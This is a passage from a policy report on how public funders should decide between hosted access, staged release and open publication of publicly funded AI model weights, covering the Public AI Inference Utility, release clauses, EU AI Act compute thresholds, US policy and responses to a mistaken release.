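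Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity in their experiments, training one module on research papers about it and leaving knowledge of ordinary code in the rest of the model. Without the module, the model was worse at predicting such papers, which shows that it knew less of the literature. The researchers did not ask it to find or exploit a flaw, so the result does not show whether it would also be worse at hacking. They acknowledge that cleanly separating abilities may be impossible when they overlap heavily.

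GLM-5.3 is a further reason for doubt, because its large gains in exploiting flaws came after pretraining. A model that is already good at programming can improve by practicing cyber tasks, without a large store of hazardous text. The scarcity of such text, which helps protect a filtered biology model, would then offer much less protection.

A public laboratory can decline to train its own model to exploit software flaws, but someone with enough computing power could do so after release. Filtering collections of working attack code out of the training data might still deny some help to novices who would only copy it. A funder should not accept filtering as a safeguard against hacking until independent testers have trained the filtered model further and found that it is still bad at exploiting flaws.

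## Choosing between download, staged release and hosted access

If tests leave real doubt about a model and filtering can't remove the danger, a public body can let people use the model without publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues would publish a model if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and suspend release if it crosses a red line. For models in between, they recommend restricted or staged release. The table lists the main options, from easiest to hardest to reverse.

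| Option | Who gets in | Who can watch | What the public body can withdraw | What it pays for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Anyone with an account | The host | Access, for one user or for everyone | Computing and staff, every year | Users evade safeguards, or the host shuts out the wrong people |
| Hosted access to internals | Approved researchers | The host | Access, but not results already copied | Computing, plus specialists to check experiments | A user records enough to rebuild part of the model |
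| Weights for vetted institutions | Institutions that sign a contract | Each institution, perhaps an inspector | Permission, but not a leaked copy | Vetting and inspections | One institution leaks the weights |
| Staged release | Larger and larger groups, then everyone | The host, until the weights go out | Access, until the weights go out | Hosting, and checks between stages | Each stage passes automatically |
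| Delayed release | Few people or none, then everyone | The host, until the release date | Access, until the release date | Hosting or storage, and research | Nobody uses the time |
| Immediate download | Everyone with the hardware | Nobody | Nothing | Very little after training | Tests missed a danger |

### From hosted use to public download

Hosted use can mean more than asking a model questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists hosted fine-tuning as a separate option, in which users train a model further for their own needs without receiving its weights. Tse and colleagues warn that this training can override a model's safeguards even though the weights stay private. A host that offers fine-tuning should therefore test each altered version before anyone uses it.

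Hosting can also attract new misusers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that an easy chat page helps people who could never have run the model themselves, some of whom will be criminals.

Researchers can study the model's internals on the host's machines, as they already do with public models on the National Deep Inference Fabric. The public body then needs staff who can tell a legitimate experiment from an attempt to copy the weights.

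Giving the weights to vetted institutions lets them work in private on their own machines, but it relies on every one of them to keep the file safe. The first Llama leaked in this way, on 3 March 2023 according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Suppose that each institution has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With n institutions, the chance of at least one leak is:

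1 − 0.98^n

That is about 10% for five institutions and 64% for fifty. A public body that admits more institutions for the sake of fairness therefore gives up much of the security that justified vetting them. It could hide a different mark in each copy to help identify who leaked it, but Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing the research papers first, then offering hosted use, and finally releasing the weights. The stages can also be different sizes of the same model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, and Commey calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Two recent graduates published their own copy of the largest version before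 OpenAI released it, so a staged release can also fail because someone else publishes an equivalent model first.

More often, the danger is that a stage ends regardless of what anyone learns from it. Z.ai announced in advance that its delay for GLM-5.3 would last two weeks. The American company Thinking Machines instead made its next step depend on testing. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company would release the weights of a small model, Inkling-Small, after testing. That is better than a date alone, but outsiders still can't tell which result would have stopped the release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* pairs staged releases with support for defenders, which gives the time between stages a purpose.

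In a delayed release, the public body keeps the weights for a set period and then publishes them, with no intermediate groups. The wait is worthwhile only if somebody can learn something during it and act on it. Theory offers little help in choosing how long to wait. In Commey's baseline case, the best head start for defenders was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because the model allowed no more than two years. Under some other assumptions, the best delay was either a few days or nearly two years, and the choice made almost no difference.

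Immediate download serves the most people at the lowest cost to the public body. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) would allow it only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed. They doubt that a licence can manage those risks, citing allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### How the Public AI Inference Utility works

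A public body that keeps the weights needs someone to run the model, which is called inference. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service, has done this for public models since September 2025. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), supercomputing centres and companies donate the computing, and software sends each request to an available machine, whichever country it is in. The service opened with Apertus and SEA-LION v4, a model from AI Singapore.

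People can use the Utility through a chat page or connect their own software to it. Hugging Face also offers the service on its site. In a comment on the Hugging Face (2025) announcement, one of its authors said that developers could send up to 20 requests a minute for free. At that rate, a bias test with 10,000 questions would take a little over eight hours.

Public AI had more than 15,000 users in the first week. Its computing partners then included Amazon Web Services, the European cloud company Exoscale, the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS and public computing centres in Germany and Australia. Intel joined later.

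Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) gives a rare published figure for what such a service costs. The team planned for about 2,500 simultaneous Apertus users, which required 24 graphics processors in Zurich and about $124,000 in Amazon credits over three months, or roughly $500,000 a year. This probably understates the full cost, because other partners handled a significant share of the traffic. But the credits lasted much longer than the team expected. Cheaper Intel machines later took over the 8B version of Apertus and also ran the European model EuroLLM and Spain's Alia models.

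Amazon's filters check requests to Apertus for abuse and prohibited topics, which adds about 5% to 8% to the response time. The filters matter less than they would on a model with private weights, because anyone can download Apertus and run it without them.

Public AI's *About us* names Metagov, an American non-profit, as the project's fiscal sponsor, which means it holds the project's money and legal responsibilities. The funders are Mozilla, the Center for Cultural Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Advertising also helps pay for free access, and the team hopes governments and other institutions will provide stable long-term funding.

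### Whether a non-profit host gives the public control

Critics of hosted access argue that it leaves a public model under private control, because whoever runs the servers decides who may use it. The Utility only partly answers this objection. Public AI describes its governance as public because anyone can see its funding, choice of models and operating principles, but this transparency gives outsiders no power to change a decision.

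Under Public AI's *Terms and Privacy*, Metagov can refuse its services to anyone "for any reason at any time". The clause, headed "Enforcement and Appeals", contains no appeal procedure. The terms also forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so an independent safety tester would need special permission to try to bypass them. The terms don't give a vote to users or to the governments behind the models.

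According to Public AI's *Become a Model Partner*, the team gives priority to hosting models with a clear national or scientific identity, a newsworthy launch, and government support. These priorities are understandable for a small team that needs donated computing, but a model built by critics of their own government would start at a disadvantage.

Privacy is also weaker than the words "public service" might suggest. The Utility does not use conversations for training by default, but unless users opt out, it may give vetted academic researchers raw copies that include usernames and email addresses. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* (Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues) says that the launch system kept user data within Swiss jurisdiction. Its writers include Amazon and Intel staff and Public AI's founder. The service's terms state that it does not currently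 offer localised data storage outside the United States. The two statements could describe different parts of the service, so a Swiss canton would have to ask which one applied to its data. The terms also tell users not to enter sensitive data at all.

None of this does much harm now, because the Utility has no monopoly. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on Public AI's own service and on Hugging Face on the same day. Anyone Metagov turns away can download the weights or find another host. If the Utility were the only place to use a model, the same terms would let one American non-profit decide who could use something another country's taxpayers had paid for.

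Fair access to a hosted model depends on whether the host must follow published admission rules and whether somebody else can overrule its decisions. State ownership alone guarantees neither, since a ministry can also refuse people without giving reasons. Access also depends on who supplies the computing. A host that relies on donations from Amazon can lose its service when they end, however good its rules are.

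### Who gatekeepers shut out

Any restriction on access needs a gatekeeper, and gatekeepers tend to favour people they already trust. An office that requires secure premises, earlier publications and a respected employer will admit the leading universities, but it will probably turn away independent researchers who might have found a fault that the universities missed. Researchers who are admitted may also soften their criticism if they have to reapply to the same office next year.

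*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators administer access instead of developers, with users sorted by whether they want to learn, explore or do frontier work. This would remove the developer's commercial interest from the decision, but a regulator whose government is proud of the model would still have a political interest.

Commey's model counts political capture of the host, break-ins, and failures that affect all users at once as harms of hosted access. The starting case sets this harm at zero, which favors hosted access. When Commey varied it, permanent hosting was the best policy in 25.8% of the combinations with the lowest harm and 12.7% of those with the highest. A funder who assumes the host will be honest and competent therefore leaves out much of the case for release.

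Small countries have particular reason to worry about losing access. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, American organisations regained access to Mythos before foreign ones did. A country that did not build a model has no vote in the legislature that controls the model's host. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, calls for middle powers to pool their resources and expand services such as the Utility. If their agreement required several members to approve an exclusion, joint ownership would stop any one member from shutting out the others. Countries outside the group would still have to ask for access, and the poorest are the least likely to be members.

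Monitoring is harder to fix, because it is also the main safety advantage of hosting. A host that records requests can notice someone trying to develop a pathogen, but also a journalist using the model to analyse leaked government files. The host could delete ordinary logs after a few days and require a court order before the police could read the rest, but deletion would make misuse spread over several months harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance and the exposure of confidential work among the risks of monitored access, and both risks become political when the state is the host.

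Supporters of restricted access can reply that good procedures deal with much of this. An independent board could decide applications under published criteria, meet a deadline and give written reasons. A separate appeal body could order the host to grant access. Boards can also judge a proposal's scientific merit without knowing who the applicants are. The managers of the Hubble Space Telescope adopted this practice in 2018, and in the first round reviewers accepted a slightly higher share of proposals led by women than of those led by men, reversing a long-standing pattern. Somebody would still have to check identities for security, but could do so separately and refuse access only on narrow grounds.

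Tan and colleagues propose separating the organisations that provide computing from those being evaluated, and making auditor access a condition of public funding. They accept that public institutions can be inefficient and open to capture, but cite the physics laboratory CERN and the European Research Council as evidence that good design can resist capture. Both are encouraging examples of sharing scarce money and equipment, but they are weaker precedents for a board that has to refuse dangerous applicants, because a research council rarely has to assess whether a competent scientist might deliberately cause an epidemic.

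An appeal procedure can correct an unfair decision about one applicant, but it doesn't protect anyone if a government abolishes the board or orders the host to hand over its logs.

### A biology model and three users

Suppose a public agency has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. In worst-case tests, it gives novices clearly more help with dangerous laboratory work than any model they could already download. A university auditor wants to check the agency's safety claims, a hospital wants to use the model to summarise patient records that must not leave its building, and a foreign researcher wants to study how the model represents proteins.

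| Option | University auditor | Hospital | Foreign researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Can test answers but not look inside | Not served | Can ask questions but not do the study |
| Hosted access to internals | Served, if the agency can't read or stop the tests | Not served | Served, if the board admits foreigners |
| Weights for vetted institutions | Served | Served, if it can secure and run the model | Probably refused |
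| Staged or delayed release | Served early | Served only after the weights come out | Served early only if the first group includes foreigners |
| Immediate download | Served | Served, if it can run the model | Served, if they can run the model |

Immediate download would suit all three, but it would also give the dangerous ability to everyone else. A delay would help only if something reduced the danger in the meantime or a comparable model came out anyway. The agency should therefore keep these weights on controlled machines for now and look for a separate solution for each user.

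Depositing a copy of the weights with a second public computing centre would meet the auditor's needs, because the agency could not read or stop tests run there. The auditor would give up only the ability to keep its own copy. The centre should keep each released version for several years so that another team can repeat the tests.

The hospital's request is a weaker argument for giving it the weights than it looks, because summarising patient records does not require unusual knowledge of pathogens. An existing open-weight model, or a version of the agency's model without its most dangerous knowledge, could do the work inside the building. The agency would have to test any such version as thoroughly as the original, because whatever it gives to hospitals may eventually leak.

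A hospital that researches infectious diseases might need the full model. The agency could install a sealed server there, but it would rely on the hospital's security staff to protect the weights. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypted models that run only after an authorised system unlocks them, which would suit this case well, but nobody has yet demonstrated this for a frontier model. Until someone does, the agency may have to refuse the hospital, which would leave its patients worse off.

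The foreign researcher can run the protein study on the second centre's machines. The board should judge the project and the risk of misuse, and should not refuse anyone for their nationality alone. But sanctions law may override the board's decision, as it can at the Utility, where users must comply with sanctions and export controls. Even if the board admits the researcher, staff in another country will be able to see their unpublished ideas. This arrangement doesn't help researchers who can't accept that, or whose government is in conflict with the agency's.

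Restricting the weights also hurts people who never apply for access. Start-ups can't build products on the weights, and nobody can adapt the full model to a language with few speakers without the agency's help. These losses are worth accepting only while the restriction keeps the model's biology capabilities from people who would misuse them. If another developer publishes a model that is just as capable in biology, the agency should weigh the losses against the benefit again.

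## Writing the requirement: conditions, deciders and law

A funder usually has to agree on the terms of release before the laboratory has a model to test. The grant agreement can require the laboratory to publish the weights in every case, or it can make publication depend on what the model can do, what other developers have published, or how much time has passed.

### Four forms of the rule

| Form | Sample wording |
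|---|---|
| Always release | "The laboratory shall publish the weights within 60 days of completing training." |
| Release unless dangerous | "The laboratory shall publish the weights within 60 days of completing training, unless the model scores above the danger threshold in Annex A." |
| Release once matched | "The laboratory shall publish the weights once another developer has published a model that scores at least as high on the tests in Annex A." |
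| Release after a delay | "The laboratory shall publish the weights 12 months after completing training." |

Suppose a public laboratory finishes a model in January. Annex A includes a test of how well a model exploits software flaws after hostile further training, with a danger threshold of 40%. The laboratory's own team scores 33% with the model, but an outside team with a bigger budget scores 41%. The best model already available for download scores 34%. In August a company will publish one that scores 42%, though nobody knows this in January. The table ignores the 60 days allowed for publication.

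| Rule | Release date if the laboratory's score counts | Release date if the outside team's score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | January | January |
| Release unless dangerous | January | None |
| Release once matched | January | August |
| Release after a delay | The following January | The following January |

If the outside team is right, a January release gives everyone the ability seven months earlier than they would otherwise get it. Under the second and third rules, whether that happens depends entirely on whose score counts. The funder should therefore take at least as much care over Annex A and the choice of tester as over the clause itself.

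An "always release" rule is easy to apply, and a ministry can't use it to withhold a model that embarrasses the government. But it would require the laboratory to publish even if both teams had scored 90%. A laboratory can still keep its best work by calling the model an unfinished experiment, or by publishing a small version and keeping the large one. The clause should cover every version that anyone outside the development team uses.

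"Release unless dangerous" fails if the danger is missing from Annex A or the testers don't try hard enough. A laboratory keen to publish has a reason to test briefly and with poor tools. It could also publish a model that scores 39% and then release a series of small improvements, so each update needs its own test. A ministry that prefers secrecy can block releases by setting the threshold so low that every useful model exceeds it.

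"Release once matched" adds the least risk, because attackers can already download an equally good model. Under this rule the public model never leads, and if every developer adopted it, nobody could release first. A laboratory could game the rule by choosing a test on which a rival does well. A fully open project could even publish its data and code, wait for a partner to train and release a similar model, and then declare its own model matched. The comparison also has to be made separately for each danger.

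A fixed delay is easy for start-ups to plan around, but in the example it holds the model back for five months after the August release has made waiting pointless. If no rival had appeared, the laboratory would have had to publish a model above the danger threshold when the delay ended. A laboratory can also easily manipulate the starting date. It can put the date off indefinitely by continuing to adjust the model, so that training is never complete, or bring it forward by counting from the end of pretraining.

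### A tiered approach

Özcan and colleagues, of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, want openness to increase with demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it. They cite dbGaP, an American database of genetic and medical information, and UK Biobank, which vet researchers and hold them to security standards. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. If none of these arrangements made a model safe enough, the developer would not release it at all.

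AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods. Özcan and colleagues recommend the UK institute's "safety case", which consists of precise claims about a system, evidence for them and an argument connecting the two. For a public model, one claim might be that a novice with the weights and €10,000 could get no further towards a biological weapon than with existing tools. Hostile training and trials with novices would supply the evidence. The argument would consist of reasons why those tests cover what real attackers might try.

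The institutes would need specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Özcan and colleagues point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews new chemistry that could affect the treaty. They also describe two 2025 reports on biological risk, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND, which both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. The Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND studied language models and was much more worried. Two competent panels could therefore put the same model in different tiers.

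The proposal gives funders options beyond publishing or withholding a model. Its weakness is the burden of proof, because nobody can demonstrate that a model will stay safe under every future modification. An official who reads "demonstrated safety" strictly could therefore refuse almost any capable model, and Özcan and colleagues give no numerical thresholds that would prevent this. They acknowledge that their policy might eventually leave most of the world without access to some models. Verified access also needs continuing money and staff, as they acknowledge, so a grant that requires tiers should pay for them.

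### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues give developers a more detailed procedure, a framework that assesses risk along four dimensions. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai, which publishes the kind of model the framework covers.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can use it anywhere, without the developer's controls |
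| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | The most dangerous things the model could do | Its abilities after hostile modification count |
| Societal resilience | How much harm society can prevent or absorb | Defenders get the model too |

A model crosses the risk threshold when the first three dimensions combined exceed what society can absorb. No dimension has its own threshold, and the developer has to judge them together. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

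The framework sorts potential attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on tools made by others, and skilled developers can alter a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing comparable to the original developer's. A funder can't dismiss a danger on the grounds that only experts could modify the model to create it, because ordinary users can download models that professional teams have modified.

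The developer then places the model in a green zone (release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) or a red zone (suspension until a new evaluation). A green model still needs documentation and some monitoring of its effects, and a yellow one needs safeguards from both the developer and the hosting platforms. The hypothetical model would probably be yellow, because its two test results fall on either side of the threshold and Tse and colleagues want developers to allow for wider uncertainty when weights will be public.

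They also match the amount of testing to how the model compares with the best closed models. A model ahead of them needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuing monitoring. A model on par with them needs standard tests, and one well behind needs only simple checks. The developer should test again after any material change in data, post-training, tools or form of release. This rule would have required new tests for GLM-5.3, which shared a base model with GLM-5.2 but differed greatly from it in hacking ability.

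The framework leaves a lot to the judgement of the developer, who may want to publish. It presents Z.ai's own handling of GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, although the restricted stage lasted only two weeks. It also makes the threshold depend on the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society. A Swiss bank may withstand attacks that would shut down a rural hospital in a poorer country. Setting the threshold for the most vulnerable place would block many useful models, but a threshold based on the developer's own country would ignore most of the people at risk.

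### Who should decide

The laboratory knows the model best and can decide fastest. But its staff want recognition for their work, and in the example their test missed the danger.

A safety institute can test the model independently and consult intelligence agencies about threats. But it has its own bias toward caution, since the public will blame it if disaster follows a release it approved but will rarely notice the benefits of a model it held back. Institutes also differ in their priorities. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Britain's was strongly committed to frontier safety, Singapore's was more interested in particular applications, and the direction of America's was uncertain.

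A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, but it can't evaluate a new model every few months. An assembly of citizens chosen by lot could help answer the same question about risk. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 people spent five months hearing evidence on abortion before recommending a change that voters approved in 2018. Such an assembly could consider what would justify withholding a publicly funded model, but it would be too slow to rule on each model and could not easily see secret test results.

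Critics of expert control object that unelected officials could veto something taxpayers have paid for. This objection is serious, particularly if the evidence is secret. But one country's voters are a tiny fraction of the people a release could harm. Switzerland has about nine million inhabitants, roughly 0.1% of the world's population, and computer attacks and diseases can spread across its borders.

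However, harm to outsiders is a poor argument for handing the decision to national experts. A Swiss safety institute is no more answerable to people in Kenya than the Swiss parliament is. Outsiders also gain from releases, as AI Singapore did from Apertus, and they have no vote on a decision to withhold one. Their interests are a reason to give them some say in whichever body decides. A funder could let institutes in several other countries see the test results and demand a delay.

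The publication of bird flu research in 2012 shows how such decisions can be made. Two teams had made strains that spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its advice three months later after seeing revised papers and hearing more evidence. It approved one paper unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government separately required an export licence for the paper from Rotterdam. Both papers were published in full, after a few bodies in a handful of countries had decided a matter that concerned everyone. The board could reconsider only because the details were still unpublished.

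A sensible division of labour follows from what each body does well. The legislature, advised by citizens if it wishes, sets the acceptable level of added risk in public. The institute tests whether a particular model exceeds it. Overruling the institute should be harder when it wants to withhold a model than when it wants to release one, because only the first kind of mistake can't be corrected later. A clause on these lines might read:

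"The laboratory shall publish the weights within 60 days of completing training, unless the safety institute finds that publication would add more risk than Annex A allows. The institute shall publish its reasons, and shall review the finding every six months and whenever another developer publishes a comparable model. Only parliament may order publication against the finding. While the weights are private, the laboratory shall offer hosted access."

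The institute could still miss its deadline. If the laboratory may then publish, an understaffed institute could let a dangerous model through, but if it must keep waiting, the institute could block a model without giving reasons. The agreement could instead let the laboratory take the tests to a second institute.

### EU law

A grant agreement can't override the law. The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including public bodies and developers outside the EU, even if the model is free. The developer normally has to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

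The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties but keeps the other two. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research use or impose special terms on companies with many users. Apertus' Apache licence qualifies, but the limited commercial terms of Meta's Muse Spark Open may not.

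The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Their developers must evaluate and attack-test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is:

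training operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
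| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |
| A possible successor | 140 billion | 15 trillion | 12.6 × 10^24 | 126% |

Apertus is therefore below the threshold, though not by much. The Act counts all the computing that went into a model, so post-training and work on images and audio bring version 1.5 a little closer to it. A 70B model would reach the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens. If the Swiss team doubled the model's size for version 2.0 and used the same amount of text, the presumption of systemic risk would apply.

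Computing power is a rough guide to danger. In a mixture of experts, only the active weights count toward training compute, so a model with 40 billion active weights, like GLM-5.2, could train on nearly 42 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model isn't dangerous.

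Someone who modifies a model can also acquire duties under the Act. Tse and colleagues describe the test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use a third of the original training computation as a rough indicator of such a change, which for the first Apertus 70B would be about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule covers companies that rebuild a model but doesn't reach people who only remove its safeguards.

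The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require safeguards, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a university, the relevant figure is €15 million, which is five times the public grant that funded BLOOM's training. If the model is open-weight, a recall order could only stop the laboratory from distributing it further. The grant agreement should therefore suspend the duty to publish while the Commission is investigating.

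### US policy since 2024

American policy has changed more often, but it has mostly not restricted open weights. In July 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended monitoring them rather than restricting them, and said the government should be ready to act if the risks grew.

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the rule exempted models whose weights were public. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, and its AI Action Plan in July encouraged American companies to publish open models. A commentary in Just Security argued that export controls on open models would not fully stop the models from spreading and would damage American influence. It recommended basing the form of release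 on each model's risk, which is similar to the tiered approach.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced models for 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework doesn't restrict open models after release.

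This means the government reviews models that a company could still withdraw but skips open models, which nobody can withdraw. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the top American products. That is a fair reason for setting priorities, but it would not apply to a capstone near the frontier. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were already considering in August whether to extend the review to open-weight models. In October the framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

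Export law also treats hosted and open-weight models unequally. The June order against Anthropic treated access to a hosted model as an export that needs a licence (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But American export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public, so publishing a model's weights can take them outside the controls. Khawam argues that the controls can still reduce risk after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run a large model are an obvious candidate.

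The US government has also avoided a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. It relied on government procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

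Stricter rules may follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
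| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The power to block an open-weight model is useful only before the weights are published. Approval in advance, as in the MONITOR Act, would therefore suit such models best, but it would also give officials the most control over a public laboratory they dislike. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though emergency powers would come sooner. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months, so they could match today's frontier long before the main rules applied.

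None of the three bills is law, and the software industry is lobbying to keep open models available. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reports the Business Software Alliance's argument that these models lower costs across the economy. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, which normally means legal protection for those who meet set conditions. Any restriction could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the right to free speech protects computer source code. It is less clear whether that right also protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that no human can read.

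### After a mistaken release

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory published in January based on its own score, and the outside team finished its tests in March. The laboratory can no longer recall the model, but it can make the dangerous version harder to find. It should remove the weights from its site and ask Hugging Face and similar platforms to take down the original and its derivatives. Tse and colleagues note that platforms don't reliably carry a model's restrictions over to modified copies.

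Two earlier cases suggest that copies of a model can remain available after it is removed. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. In 2024 Runway took down its copy of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, and users soon put up another. A removal may hurt honest users first, because their software often downloads a model automatically from its usual address. The laboratory should therefore offer them a replacement on the same day.

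The laboratory needs to take some care when warning the public that a model is unusually good at exploiting software, because criminals will hear the warning too. Security researchers deal with a similar problem by privately telling a software maker about a flaw before they publish it. The laboratory could likewise brief the most exposed organisations first and announce the danger publicly a few days later, without explaining how to get the model to exploit software. Honest users also need the public warning, since a company that has built the model into its product may have to replace it.

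A corrected version protects only people who want the fault fixed. Society has to rely on other defences against everyone else, and the right defences depend on the danger. For a hacking model, the laboratory can use the model to find flaws in widely used software, report them and help volunteers fix them. For a biological danger, governments can require companies that make DNA to check what customers order. Tse and colleagues list such checks among the measures that make a society more resilient. Özcan and colleagues want national agencies to have teams that track AI-enabled attacks and to hold joint exercises with other countries.

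The laboratory can't watch the downloaded copies, but it can learn something about them indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, checking derivatives on public platforms, and sharing early warnings between organisations. If hosts suddenly see many attempts at one kind of fraud, people with downloaded models are probably trying it too.

All of this costs money, and by then the grant may have run out and the researchers may have moved on. A funder can reserve part of the budget for the two years after release and require the laboratory to name someone to take calls during that time. It can also ask the laboratory to list the banks, hospitals, software maintainers and government agencies it would call first, and to rehearse those calls before it publishes anything.
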